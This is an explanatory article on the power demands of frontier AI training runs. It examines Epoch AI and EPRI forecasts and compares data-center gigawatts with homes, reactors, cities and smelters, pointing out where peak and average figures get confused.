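# AI training power measured in reactors and cities: Epoch AI's forecasts and the gigawatt data centers built since 2024

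## Gigawatts compared with reactors, cities and national grids

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips process a large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The whole computation is called a training run, and researchers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. The chips sit in data centers with networking and cooling equipment, all of which needs electricity.

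By 2024 the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. In August 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a report on whether this growth could technically continue until 2030. It examined four constraints that might stop it: electric power, chip manufacturing capacity, training data, and latency, the unavoidable delay in a computation whose steps have to follow one another. For each constraint, Epoch estimated the largest training run it would allow in 2030, as an 80% confidence interval.

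| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, many sites across the US | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP, a 2 followed by 29 zeros, will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which itself took 10,000 times more than GPT-2 did in 2019. Epoch expected the supply of power to be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips. It mostly did not address whether anyone would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

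Epoch estimates that a run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts. Few people have a sense of how much power that is, so Epoch and others convert such numbers into homes, reactors, cities and shares of a national grid. These comparisons are mostly sound as rough guides to size, but many of them compare different kinds of quantities, and the mismatch is sometimes large enough to reverse the conclusion.

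### Power, energy and capacity

A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is a rate of electricity use. A load of 1 GW uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy every hour, or 8,760 GWh in a year. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 310 GWh. That would average 35 MW over a year, or 129 MW over 100 days, a common length for recent large training runs. The electricity supplier has to plan for the larger number.

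Capacity is the most power that a site can draw or a plant can deliver, and average use is lower. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, defines power demand as the peak for the whole data center, and cautions that a site with 100 MW of capacity probably won't consume 100 MW around the clock. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, said that the data centers it serves draw 60% of their capacity on average, while experts whom Epoch consulted put the figure at 40–50%. Those numbers cover data centers of every kind. Training seems to keep the equipment busier, and Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 assumed an average draw of about three-quarters of the peak. The calculations below use the same fraction, though it may be too high for a campus that also does other work.

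A power figure also depends on which equipment it counts. IT power is the capacity available to the chips, servers and network equipment. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model of 2024, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 700 watts. Epoch multiplied 700 by 1.96 to cover the rest of the servers and the network, which gives 1,372 watts of IT power per chip. It then multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 to get about 1,650 watts, which it rounded to 1,700. At 1,700 watts per chip, the 16,000 chips give a peak facility power of 27 MW.

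### Homes

An average US household uses about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a continuous draw of a little over 1.1 kilowatts. Epoch used a figure of roughly 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's peak of 27 MW equals the average use of some 23,000 households. If the cluster averaged three-quarters of its peak, it would use as much as about 17,000 households.

The usual equivalent for a gigawatt site is a million homes, the figure given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). That is about a fifth too high, even for a site that runs at full power all year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), also published by Epoch, puts a household's use at around 29 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 1.21 kilowatts, so 1 GW matches the use of about 830,000 homes. EPRI gives a similar figure of 800,000 homes for a 1,000 MW data center. At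 three-quarters load, the same site matches around 620,000 homes. A million homes is still close enough to give a rough sense of scale.

### Reactors

The reactor is a better yardstick, because reactors run close to full output most of the time. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear explained*, the United States had 94 operating reactors in March 2026 with a combined capacity of 98,441 MW, an average of 1,047 MW each. They ran at 91% of capacity in 2025, so the average reactor delivered about 950 MW. Both figures are close to the rule of thumb of 1 GW for a typical reactor, which Mueller (2021) gave in *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* for the US Department of Energy.

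US reactors vary in size more than the rule suggests. The two at Prairie Island in Minnesota have a capacity of about 520 MW each, and the largest, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, has about 1,400 MW. A plant can also have several reactors. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said in remarks carried by the American Public Power Association that the energy demands of training would soon rival the output of the largest nuclear power plants. The largest in the US, Vogtle in Georgia, has four reactors and a capacity of 4,530 MW, so Sevilla was talking about four or five gigawatts, roughly four times the output of a single reactor.

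### Two ways to take a share of the grid

The US has about 1,200 GW of installed generating capacity. In 2023 its power stations produced 4,178 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 GWh), an average of 477 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. Average output is lower than capacity because solar, wind and hydroelectric plants depend on weather and water, and because demand rises and falls. A 30 GW load is therefore 2.5% of installed capacity but 6.3% of average production.

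Writers on the subject fairly often confuse capacity with average output. Bye, in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, wrote that the United States "produces only around 1,200 GW in total", which is the capacity figure. A note in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* makes the opposite mistake, giving the country about 500 GW of "total power capacity", which is close to its average output. The same guide projects that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and puts 30 GW at about 5% of "average current power generation capacity" in the US, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the UK. Epoch calculated these percentages from the electricity each country generated in 2024, so they are shares of average output. In its newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) called the denominator average grid load, which is clearer.

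AI's share of US power can appear flat while its load grows if the percentages use different denominators. In its summary of the work with EPRI, Epoch AI wrote that more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the US by 2030 would approach 5% of the country's generation capacity. The 30 GW figure for 2027 is also given as 5%, although 50 GW is two-thirds more. Measured against average production, 50 GW is more than 10%.

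A load stated at its peak is most naturally compared with another peak load. Epoch AI does this in a chart of the power capacity of AI chips, with reference lines for the peak demands of New York State (about 31 GW), the Netherlands (19 GW) and New Zealand (7 GW).

### Fairwater and Los Angeles

The best-known city comparison is the title of Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025). Epoch projected that the Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would consume 3.3 GW once its fourth building was running, while the city of Los Angeles used about 2.4 GW on average in 2023. It also said the campus would need the equivalent of three to four large nuclear reactors.

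Epoch AI's newsletter version said that 3.3 GW is the peak load and 2.4 GW the average. A reader commented that the title didn't follow, since the campus's theoretical maximum is a poor guide to what it will actually use. The objection is right, and the table shows how much the difference between peak and actual use matters. The table's later rows use a newer estimate from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which puts the finished campus's IT power at 2,263 MW. Epoch's default PUE at peak is about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

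| Fairwater, as projected | Power | Share of Los Angeles's 2.4 GW average |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power at peak, 2025 estimate | 3.3 GW | 138% |
| The same, at three-quarters load | 2.5 GW | 103% |
| Facility power at peak, from 2026 IT estimate and PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 | 2.7 to 3.2 GW | 113 to 132% |
| The same, at three-quarters load | 2.0 to 2.4 GW | 85 to 99% |
| IT power only, at capacity, 2026 estimate | 2.26 GW | 94% |

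The campus and the city draw about the same power on average, though the newer estimate puts the campus slightly lower. If the campus ran at the 40–60% load typical of data centers in general, it would draw much less than the city.

Los Angeles probably has a higher peak demand than Fairwater. Fairwater's 3.3 GW is 1.375 times the city's average demand, so the city's peak is higher if it is more than 37.5% above that average. Epoch's guide to AI data centers puts Seattle's consumption at 9 million megawatt-hours a year, or 1 GW on average, and Ostrovsky puts its peak at about 1.7 GW, which is about 70% above the average. At the same ratio, Los Angeles would peak at around 4.1 GW. The ratio may differ somewhat because the two cities have different climates, but Los Angeles would need unusually flat demand to peak below 3.3 GW.

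Comparisons with Seattle have used both the city's peak demand and its average. Ostrovsky compared the peak with the 1.7 GW capacity of the first phase of a new Meta data center, a like-for-like comparison because both figures are maximums. The guide to data centers compared the average with the needs of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. EPRI lists that campus at 1.2 GW, which would cover Seattle's average demand but only about 70% of its peak.

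The last row of the Fairwater table is less of a mismatch than it looks, because two errors nearly cancel. Leaving out cooling makes a site look smaller, while using capacity instead of average draw makes it look bigger. With a PUE of 1.3 and three-quarters load, the whole facility's average draw is 1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98 times its IT capacity. For the same reason, the comparison is fairer than it seems when Epoch's ranking of data centers by IT power gives San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW for scale.

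These calculations are more precise than the data behind them. Epoch reports that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Fairwater, that gives a range of 1.6 to 3.2 GW, and Epoch called its 2025 estimate for this campus more speculative than its others. The reactor comparison is less affected by this uncertainty because it is less precise. At 3.3 GW, the campus would need 3.2 average US reactors by capacity or 3.5 by average output, but only 2.4 reactors the size of Grand Gulf.

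### Grok 4 and a town of 4,000

City comparisons concern power, but Ostrovsky made one about energy, equating the final training of Grok 4 with a year's use by a town of 4,000 Americans. The figure counts all energy, including gasoline and heating fuel, though most readers will picture only electricity. Epoch AI divided total US energy consumption, 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year, by 340 million people, which gives about 81,000 kilowatt-hours per person. At that rate, the 310 GWh used in the final training would cover about 3,800 people.

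The town is much bigger if we count only electricity. US generation of 4,178 terawatt-hours comes to about 12,300 kilowatt-hours per person, including offices and factories as well as homes, so 310 GWh matches a year's electricity for about 25,000 people. It would supply 31,000 homes for a year if we count only household use. These comparisons seem more natural because the 310 GWh is itself electricity, and they make the training run look six or seven times larger. An average US reactor would produce the same energy in about two weeks.

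### Aluminum smelters

A city's demand comes from many small users, so the largest existing single users are a better guide to whether one site can draw gigawatts. In 2024 Epoch AI observed that aluminum smelters demand up to around a gigawatt "but not much more", citing one in Australia at 850 MW, and called multi-gigawatt facilities unprecedented.

Larger smelters were already running. Hillside, in South Africa, draws 1,140 MW virtually every minute of the year, according to the chief executive of its owner, South32, quoted in Mining Weekly's *South32, Eskom jointly exploring post-2031 power options for Hillside Aluminium*. Joburg ETC gives its peak as 1,205 MW. A smelter's peak and average draw are thus almost the same, so comparisons with smelters avoid most of the problems described above.

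Aluminium Bahrain, or Alba, is even bigger. The business publication MEED reported a constant load of 1,650 MW before the company's last big expansion, which required another 800 MW according to GE's *When Hardware Met Software* (2017), for a total of about 2.4 GW. Production figures give a rough check. The Citizen's *Eskom, South32 forge deal to power Africa’s largest aluminium smelter* puts Hillside's annual electricity use at 10.3 terawatt-hours and its output at 720,000 tonnes, or about 14,300 kilowatt-hours per tonne. At that rate, the 1.62 million tonnes Alba made in 2025 (HSE Review, 2026) would take 23 terawatt-hours, an average of 2.6 GW.

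So Alba, a single industrial site, probably draws about as much power on average as Fairwater would at three-quarters load. But Alba has its own power stations, which had 2,100 MW of capacity even before the expansion, so it is a precedent mainly for sites that can generate their own power. Epoch's report mentions a different precedent in the US, the pumped storage station in Bath County, Virginia, which can deliver 3 GW and probably draws about as much while it pumps water uphill. But the operator of such a station can choose to pump when electricity is plentiful.

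### One place, one time

A data center can need only a small share of a country's electricity and still be hard to supply locally. Epoch estimates that Fairwater would take about 0.5% of US electricity, but says that supplying so much to a small region would be challenging. The data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trained Grok 4 had a peak capacity of around 150 MW at the time. That is 0.03% of average US production, but EPRI put it at 5% of the local utility's peak demand, which implies a peak of about 3 GW for the utility's whole territory. Adding a campus with Fairwater's 3.3 GW would have more than doubled that peak.

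Timing also limits how much of the country's spare capacity data centers could use. Its 1,200 GW of capacity exceeds average production of 477 GW by over 700 GW, enough for two hundred Fairwaters, but much of that difference is solar panels at night or wind turbines in calm weather. Much of the rest is plants that utilities hold for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and a data center that runs day and night will need electricity in those hours too.

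## How training compute is turned into a power forecast

Epoch AI got its figure of about 6 GW for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train on Meta's 27 MW cluster. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about 4.1-fold a year, and six more years of that growth would multiply Llama's total by roughly 5,000, to 2e29 FLOP. If nothing else changed, such a run would need 27 MW × 5,000 = 135 GW, more than a quarter of average US electricity production.

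Epoch expected three changes to bring this down. Chips had been doing about 28% more operations per watt each year, which would make them about four times as efficient by 2030. Developers would also switch from 16-bit numbers, which Meta used for Llama, to 8-bit ones. These are less precise, but an H100 can process about twice as many of them per second. Finally, runs would get longer. Their length had been growing 20% a year, so Llama's 72 days would become about 216 by 2030, and spreading the same computation over three times as long takes only a third as much power.

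Power in 2030 = 27 MW × growth in computation ÷ (chip efficiency × number format × run length)

= 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch rounded this to 6 GW. Without the rounding at each step, the same yearly rates give 4.9 GW. Both figures, like the 27 MW, are peak facility power.

### Changing one input at a time

The table varies only the rate of compute growth and keeps Epoch's values for the other inputs. The two rates are the ends of a 90% confidence interval that Epoch's researchers gave for the largest models.

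| Change | Peak facility power in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 GW |
| Runs stay at 72 days | 17 GW |
| Runs last a full year | 3.3 GW |
| Training stays at 16 bits | 11 GW |
| Training moves to 4 bits, doubling efficiency again | 2.8 GW |
| Chip efficiency grows 40% a year | 3.0 GW |
| Computation grows 3.6-fold a year | 2.4 GW |
| Computation grows 4.9-fold a year | 16 GW |

Developers control run length more directly than any other input. For the same amount of computation, a longer run needs less power but no less energy, since 17 GW for 72 days and 5.6 GW for 216 days use about the same energy. Epoch thought runs of more than a year unlikely, because developers would want to start again with better algorithms. It also calculated that a 5 GW campus in 2030 could reach 2e29 FLOP in a run of over 300 days, but only about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days.

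The formula leaves out utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves in practice. EPRI puts this at 30–40% for most large runs and found no clear trend. Leaving it out therefore seems reasonable for the kind of training that produced Llama, but it is less safe for the newer methods discussed below.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

The forecast that EPRI published with Epoch in August 2025 does the same division with yearly growth rates, and gives each rate a range:

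Growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

The forecast assumes that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. Chip efficiency had improved by 26% a year across a broad set of 47 chips and by 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips. EPRI averaged the two rates to get 33% for its low case. Its high case adds a switch to 8-bit training that doubles efficiency over five years, which raises the rate to 52%.

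Training runs had been getting 26–50% longer each year, but EPRI expected them to lengthen by only 10–20% a year from then on. Many runs already lasted about 100 days, and earlier research by Epoch's staff had found that runs longer than 14 or 15 months make no sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. The expected slowdown in run length is the main reason power grows faster in the forecast than it did in the past.

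With the middle value of each range, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year. EPRI also drew many random combinations of the three rates, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. From these results, it forecast that the largest runs would need 1–2 GW of peak facility power by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

The forecast also depends on the starting power. The main text gives a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, but the published range better fits the 80 MW trendline in the appendix: 80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW, and 80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW. Starting from 100 MW would give 5 to 21 GW, and starting from the roughly 150 MW that xAI used for Grok 3, the largest run known at the time, would give 8 to 31 GW. EPRI chose the lower start because a trend through several large models is less erratic than one through the record holders alone.

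The range is wide mostly because of compounding. Growth of 2.9-fold a year is about a third faster than 2.2-fold, but after five years the result is four times as large. The inputs also affect one another in ways the random draws leave out. If training runs stop getting longer, developers could build bigger clusters to keep computation growing, which leads to the upper end of the range, or accept slower growth. Epoch AI therefore also extrapolated the past growth in power of 2.2-fold a year, which gives a figure near the bottom of the range.

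These calculations don't show whether anyone could supply the power. EPRI did not model supply limits in detail, and thought it unclear whether 10 GW training runs would be feasible by 2030, even if spread across several sites.

### Measuring the machines

A third method uses data on the computers instead of the training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles public data on about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and 2025. Each system used AI chips on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The paper bases its trends on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started.

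Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues multiplied each chip's rated power by the number of chips, by 2.03 to account for other hardware, and by the PUE for that year. For an H100 in 2025, this gives about 1,560 watts, a little below Epoch's 1,700. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so it could miss some of the largest machines.

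Peak power needs of the leading systems roughly doubled each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6- to 2.2-fold growth. In January 2019 the largest was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research, at 13 MW. In March 2025 it was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, at about 300 MW after xAI doubled the number of chips there. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the trend from Colossus to 9 GW in June 2030.

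That figure is sensitive to small differences in the rate. Pilz and colleagues also describe the trend as a doubling every 13 months, which gives about 9 GW, while a doubling every 12 months would give 11 GW. The ends of the confidence interval give 3.5 and 19 GW. A line drawn from Summit to Colossus has growth of only 1.7-fold a year, which would give a little over 4 GW, but Summit was unusually large for its time and its owners didn't build it to train commercial models.

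| Method | Starting point | Growth per year | Peak facility power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 27 MW, one run in 2024 | 2.4× | 6 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch, 2025 | 80 MW, trend in large runs | 2.2–2.9× | 4–16 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 300 MW, largest machine | 1.9–2.0× | 9 GW |

The middle of EPRI's range, 2.6-fold annual growth from 80 MW, comes to 9.5 GW, almost the same as the 9 GW forecast by Pilz and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because the Pilz forecast starts nearly four times higher and grows more slowly. It is also a forecast for a whole machine, which can be much larger than any training run that uses it, while EPRI's is for a single run. The 2024 calculation is lower than both because it starts from Llama 3.1, a fairly modest run, and allows for runs becoming three times as long. I would not treat the three as independent confirmation of one another,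 because Epoch's staff worked on all of them and they share much of the same data.

### How much of the work is the final run?

All the forecasts of training power assume that a developer will use a very large cluster to train one model. But so far, final training runs have used a small part of developers' computing. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). The runs that directly produced its released models, including GPT-4.5, took about 10% of the R&D money. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data.

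Final training runs also account for a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock market filings and estimated the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without it. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. But a rented chip takes up power capacity whether it is busy or not, so spending is the more useful measure here.

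A small share of a year's spending can still pay for a large cluster for a few months. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical price then, $5 billion would rent about 285,000 H100s for a year, so the run used roughly 14–35% of OpenAI's average R&D capacity while it lasted.

The 2030 forecast seems harder to reconcile with these shares. A 6 GW run lasting 216 days averages about 3.5 GW over a year. If final runs still took 10% of R&D computing, the developer would need around 35 GW for R&D alone, while Epoch and EPRI expected all AI in the United States to have a little over 50 GW. Even at MiniMax's 22.6%, it would need 16 GW. So for a run of this size, developers would probably have to put a much larger share of their computing into final runs than they did in 2024.

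They might not, for at least two reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who argued that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long and costly run. Developers also need the same chips for inference. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI power in 2025. The split differs between companies. R&D accounted for about 74% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference.

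### Reinforcement learning

Until recently, nearly all the computation in a training run went into pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of existing data. Developers now add more and more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful answers. Epoch AI guessed that for OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series of 2024, this extra training took 1% to 30% as much computation as had gone into the underlying model. EPRI expected growing use of reinforcement learning to help keep total computation rising, even if pretraining slowed.

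Reinforcement learning could also raise the power needed per FLOP, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, with an even lower range for reinforcement learning in their appendix. If half of the FLOP in a 2030 run went to reinforcement learning at 12.5% utilization and half to pretraining at 25%, the run would need 1.5 times as many chips as one with pretraining alone, and Epoch's 5.6 GW would become 8.4 GW. The true increase may be smaller, since less busy chips also draw less power. EPRI noted that this kind of training may also be easier to spread over several sites, so total demand could rise while the largest single site stayed the same size.

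### The largest runs so far

| Model | Released | Peak facility power for training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 22 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 27 MW |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 68–170 MW |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | about 150 MW |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 150 MW, possibly more |

The GPT-4.5 figure is 1,700 watts multiplied by Epoch's range for the number of chips. The others follow EPRI and Epoch AI. Grok 4's figure is uncertain because xAI was expanding Colossus at the time, and EPRI could not tell how many chips were running.

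Up to early 2025, the largest training runs matched or exceeded the forecast. Grok 3 took about 4e26 FLOP to train, 20 times as much as GPT-4, and used nearly seven times as much power. It came a little under two years after GPT-4, so power grew about 2.7-fold a year. From Grok 3's 150 MW, the largest run's power would only have to double each year to reach the 2024 forecast of about 6 GW in 2030.

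Growth in training compute then slowed. OpenAI had used about 100 times more computation for each new generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected training runs to return to the old trend, though perhaps not for long. It also pointed out that companies had kept building data centers in the meantime. They would therefore have plenty of capacity for a much larger run if they wanted one.

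If the trend did resume, EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run would need about 390 to 670 MW by the end of 2026. At 4.2-fold growth from Grok 3, it would use around 7e27 FLOP by early 2027. Outsiders can't easily check whether any developer has started a run this large, because many developers don't disclose their hardware and models come out months after training begins. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference. Those estimates are more useful for gauging a developer's total demand for power than that of its largest run.

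Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs needed, so the size of a machine is a poor guide to the size of the runs. Some of this gap comes from their method, which rates each machine by its speed in the fastest number format, often 8-bit, although most models still trained at 16 bits. On an H100, that explains a factor of two. Companies may also build more capacity than one run needs to stay flexible. EPRI gives the example of a campus of about 2 GW that Amazon planned with Anthropic. It could hold a single very large run, but Amazon could also use it for inference and smaller models if nobody needed a run that large.

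## How much power one AI developer could obtain

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI expected a 2030 training run to need 6 GW. It estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by then, and that one developer could get 2 to 45 GW by linking data centers across the United States. Both ranges are peak facility power.

### One campus

Amazon had already come close to the low end, with a contract for up to 960 MW from a 2.5 GW nuclear plant beside a campus it owns in Pennsylvania. That is 35 times the power Llama 3.1 needed. The high end came from press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW campus. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, had said that sites for a 1 GW data center exist, but one for 5 GW would be hard to find.

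Few power plants could supply several gigawatts to a neighboring data center. Epoch counted at least 27 in the US with more than 2.5 GW of capacity, the largest being the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee Dam, but their owners had probably promised much of the output to other customers. Two utilities wanted to limit Amazon's deal to 300 MW, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the cost of the grid. Epoch found only two plants above 3 GW that companies had built since 2000, and one of them, in Florida, took about five years to complete after it got its permit.

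A bigger campus would therefore have to draw on the wider grid. To estimate what one region can supply, Epoch looked at Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the country, where nearly 300 data centers had connections for 5 GW at peak. The utility Dominion was planning for growth of 10–15% a year, which would bring the total to 9 to 12 GW after six years. Epoch settled on about 10 GW for all the region's data centers combined, and thought a local grid unlikely to support a single campus larger than that.

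### Many campuses

For a run spread over many sites, Epoch started from all US data centers and worked down to one company's share.

| Step | Peak facility power |
|---|---|
| All US data centers in 2024 | 40 GW |
| All US data centers in 2030, at 15% growth a year | 90 GW |
| Uses other than AI in 2030, at 8% growth a year from 37 GW | 60 GW |
| Left for AI | 30 GW |
| Available for one run, at 26% of AI capacity | 8 GW |

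The starting figure is an estimate. US data centers used a little over 20 GW on average. If that was 40–60% of their capacity, they could draw 33 to 50 GW in total. The 26% figure is based on the assumption that the best-equipped company has a third of all AI capacity and uses 80% of it for a single training run.

The range of 2 to 45 GW is wide partly because AI's share is the difference between two much larger numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 12 GW and the largest run would get 3 GW. At 20%, AI would get about 60 GW and the largest run would get 16 GW.

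The 80% looks high, since OpenAI seems to have used only 14–35% of its research capacity for GPT-4.5. But developers' total capacity has grown faster than this calculation implies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI was renting data centers with 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and that the company's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If OpenAI reaches that, it will have more than 8 GW in total about three years early, though it would still have to commit most of that to one model.

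### Linking the sites

Sites can share a training run because the model processes its data in large batches. Each site keeps a copy of the model and works through part of the batch. The sites then exchange their results, update their copies and start the next batch. They communicate only once per batch, which limits how much the distance between them slows training.

On an 11,000 km fiber loop joining the main US data center hubs, each exchange of data would take at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still fit about 240 million exchanges, which Epoch calculated was enough for 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the run it projected for 2030. Bandwidth, the amount of data the links can carry per second, was a somewhat tighter limit. Epoch expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second (a petabit is a million gigabits), enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Developers could also add more fiber, which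 would cost little compared with the chips.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* laid out a design for a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites (the subtitle has a dozen). Each site would be near a gas plant in the eastern US with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fiber network would connect them. The chips would spend nearly five seconds on each batch and the sites about 0.22 seconds exchanging results, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than on one campus. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. The run would reach 5e28 FLOP, a quarter of the 2030 projection, because the design uses 2025 chips and stops after 100 days.

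The weak point of such a network is its power supply. Rock Springs in Maryland, the plant with the most spare capacity, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data center that relied on it would need electricity in those hours too, unless its operator agreed to cut its use. Epoch conceded that these particular plants were unlikely to be available. It also expected developers to prefer single campuses up to several gigawatts, since a network has more points of failure and needs separate permits for each site.

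### What power costs and how long it takes

Power is cheap compared with chips. In 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, cooling included. Epoch calculated that enough gas generation for one chip would cost $1,500 to $4,000 to build and about $2,000 to run. At the high end, power would add 20% to the price of the chip. Epoch expected this share to double to 40% by 2030, because a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power. Those chips would compute eight times as fast and use a quarter as much energy per operation.

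The high end includes equipment to capture the plant's carbon dioxide, which no one has used at scale. Without it, the same calculation gives less than 12% in 2024 and less than 24% in 2030. Gas plants have since become more expensive. Epoch used $900 per kilowatt for a plant without carbon capture, but in July 2026 analysts at the bank BNP Paribas, quoted in Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, put a new plant at about $3,000. At that price, a 1 GW plant would cost $3 billion, still only 6% of the $50 billion that Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis give as the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center.

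Money does less to shorten the wait for power. According to Epoch's 2024 report, transmission lines take about 10 years, new power plants wait an average of five years to connect to the grid, and large transformers take up to two years to arrive. Epoch's article on decentralized training reported that data center requests to connect 200 MW or more were taking over 55 months. Because of these delays, Epoch assumed in 2024 that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. That cautious assumption is a major reason Epoch found power to be the tightest limit.

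### The case that power is the main limit

Many people in the industry went further than Epoch. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that China would win the AI race, citing its advantage in power. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness*, his widely read 2024 essay series about a race to build human-level AI.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) forecast that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, with a single training run using 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, frontier training alone would take 20 to 25 GW. EPRI's forecast is much lower, with the largest run using 1–2 GW in 2028.

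Anthropic reasoned that a gigawatt data center takes up to two years to build, so a site that opens in 2028 needs its permits by 2026, and many of the reviews take at least two years. It added that China had connected over 400 GW of new generation in the previous year, compared with several dozen gigawatts in the US. Anthropic had a reason to stress the problem, since it wanted faster permits and the use of federal land, but it also wrote that the executive branch could fix much of it without new laws.

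### Epoch's reply and its caveats

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (December 2025), a newsletter that gives its authors' own views, argued that US power supply had been flat for decades mainly because demand was flat, so nobody had yet tried the easier ways to expand supply. It assumed that AI would need 100 GW by 2030, more than the 30 to 80 GW in the forecast it cited, and examined whether gas, solar power and demand response could provide that much.

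One estimate of new gas power is based on the production targets of GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, which total around 245 GW worldwide for 2026 to 2030. The US accounts for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If American buyers took the same shares of the turbines, they would get about 70 GW, of which grid planners would count on about 80%, or 57 GW, at peak demand. Mitsubishi and smaller makers would add to this, but utilities and factories also want turbines.

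For solar, the authors assumed that new panels would be added at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, which gives 200 GW in five years. They divided this by five to allow for nights and clouds, leaving 40 GW. They knew of no gigawatt data center planned to run mainly on solar power.

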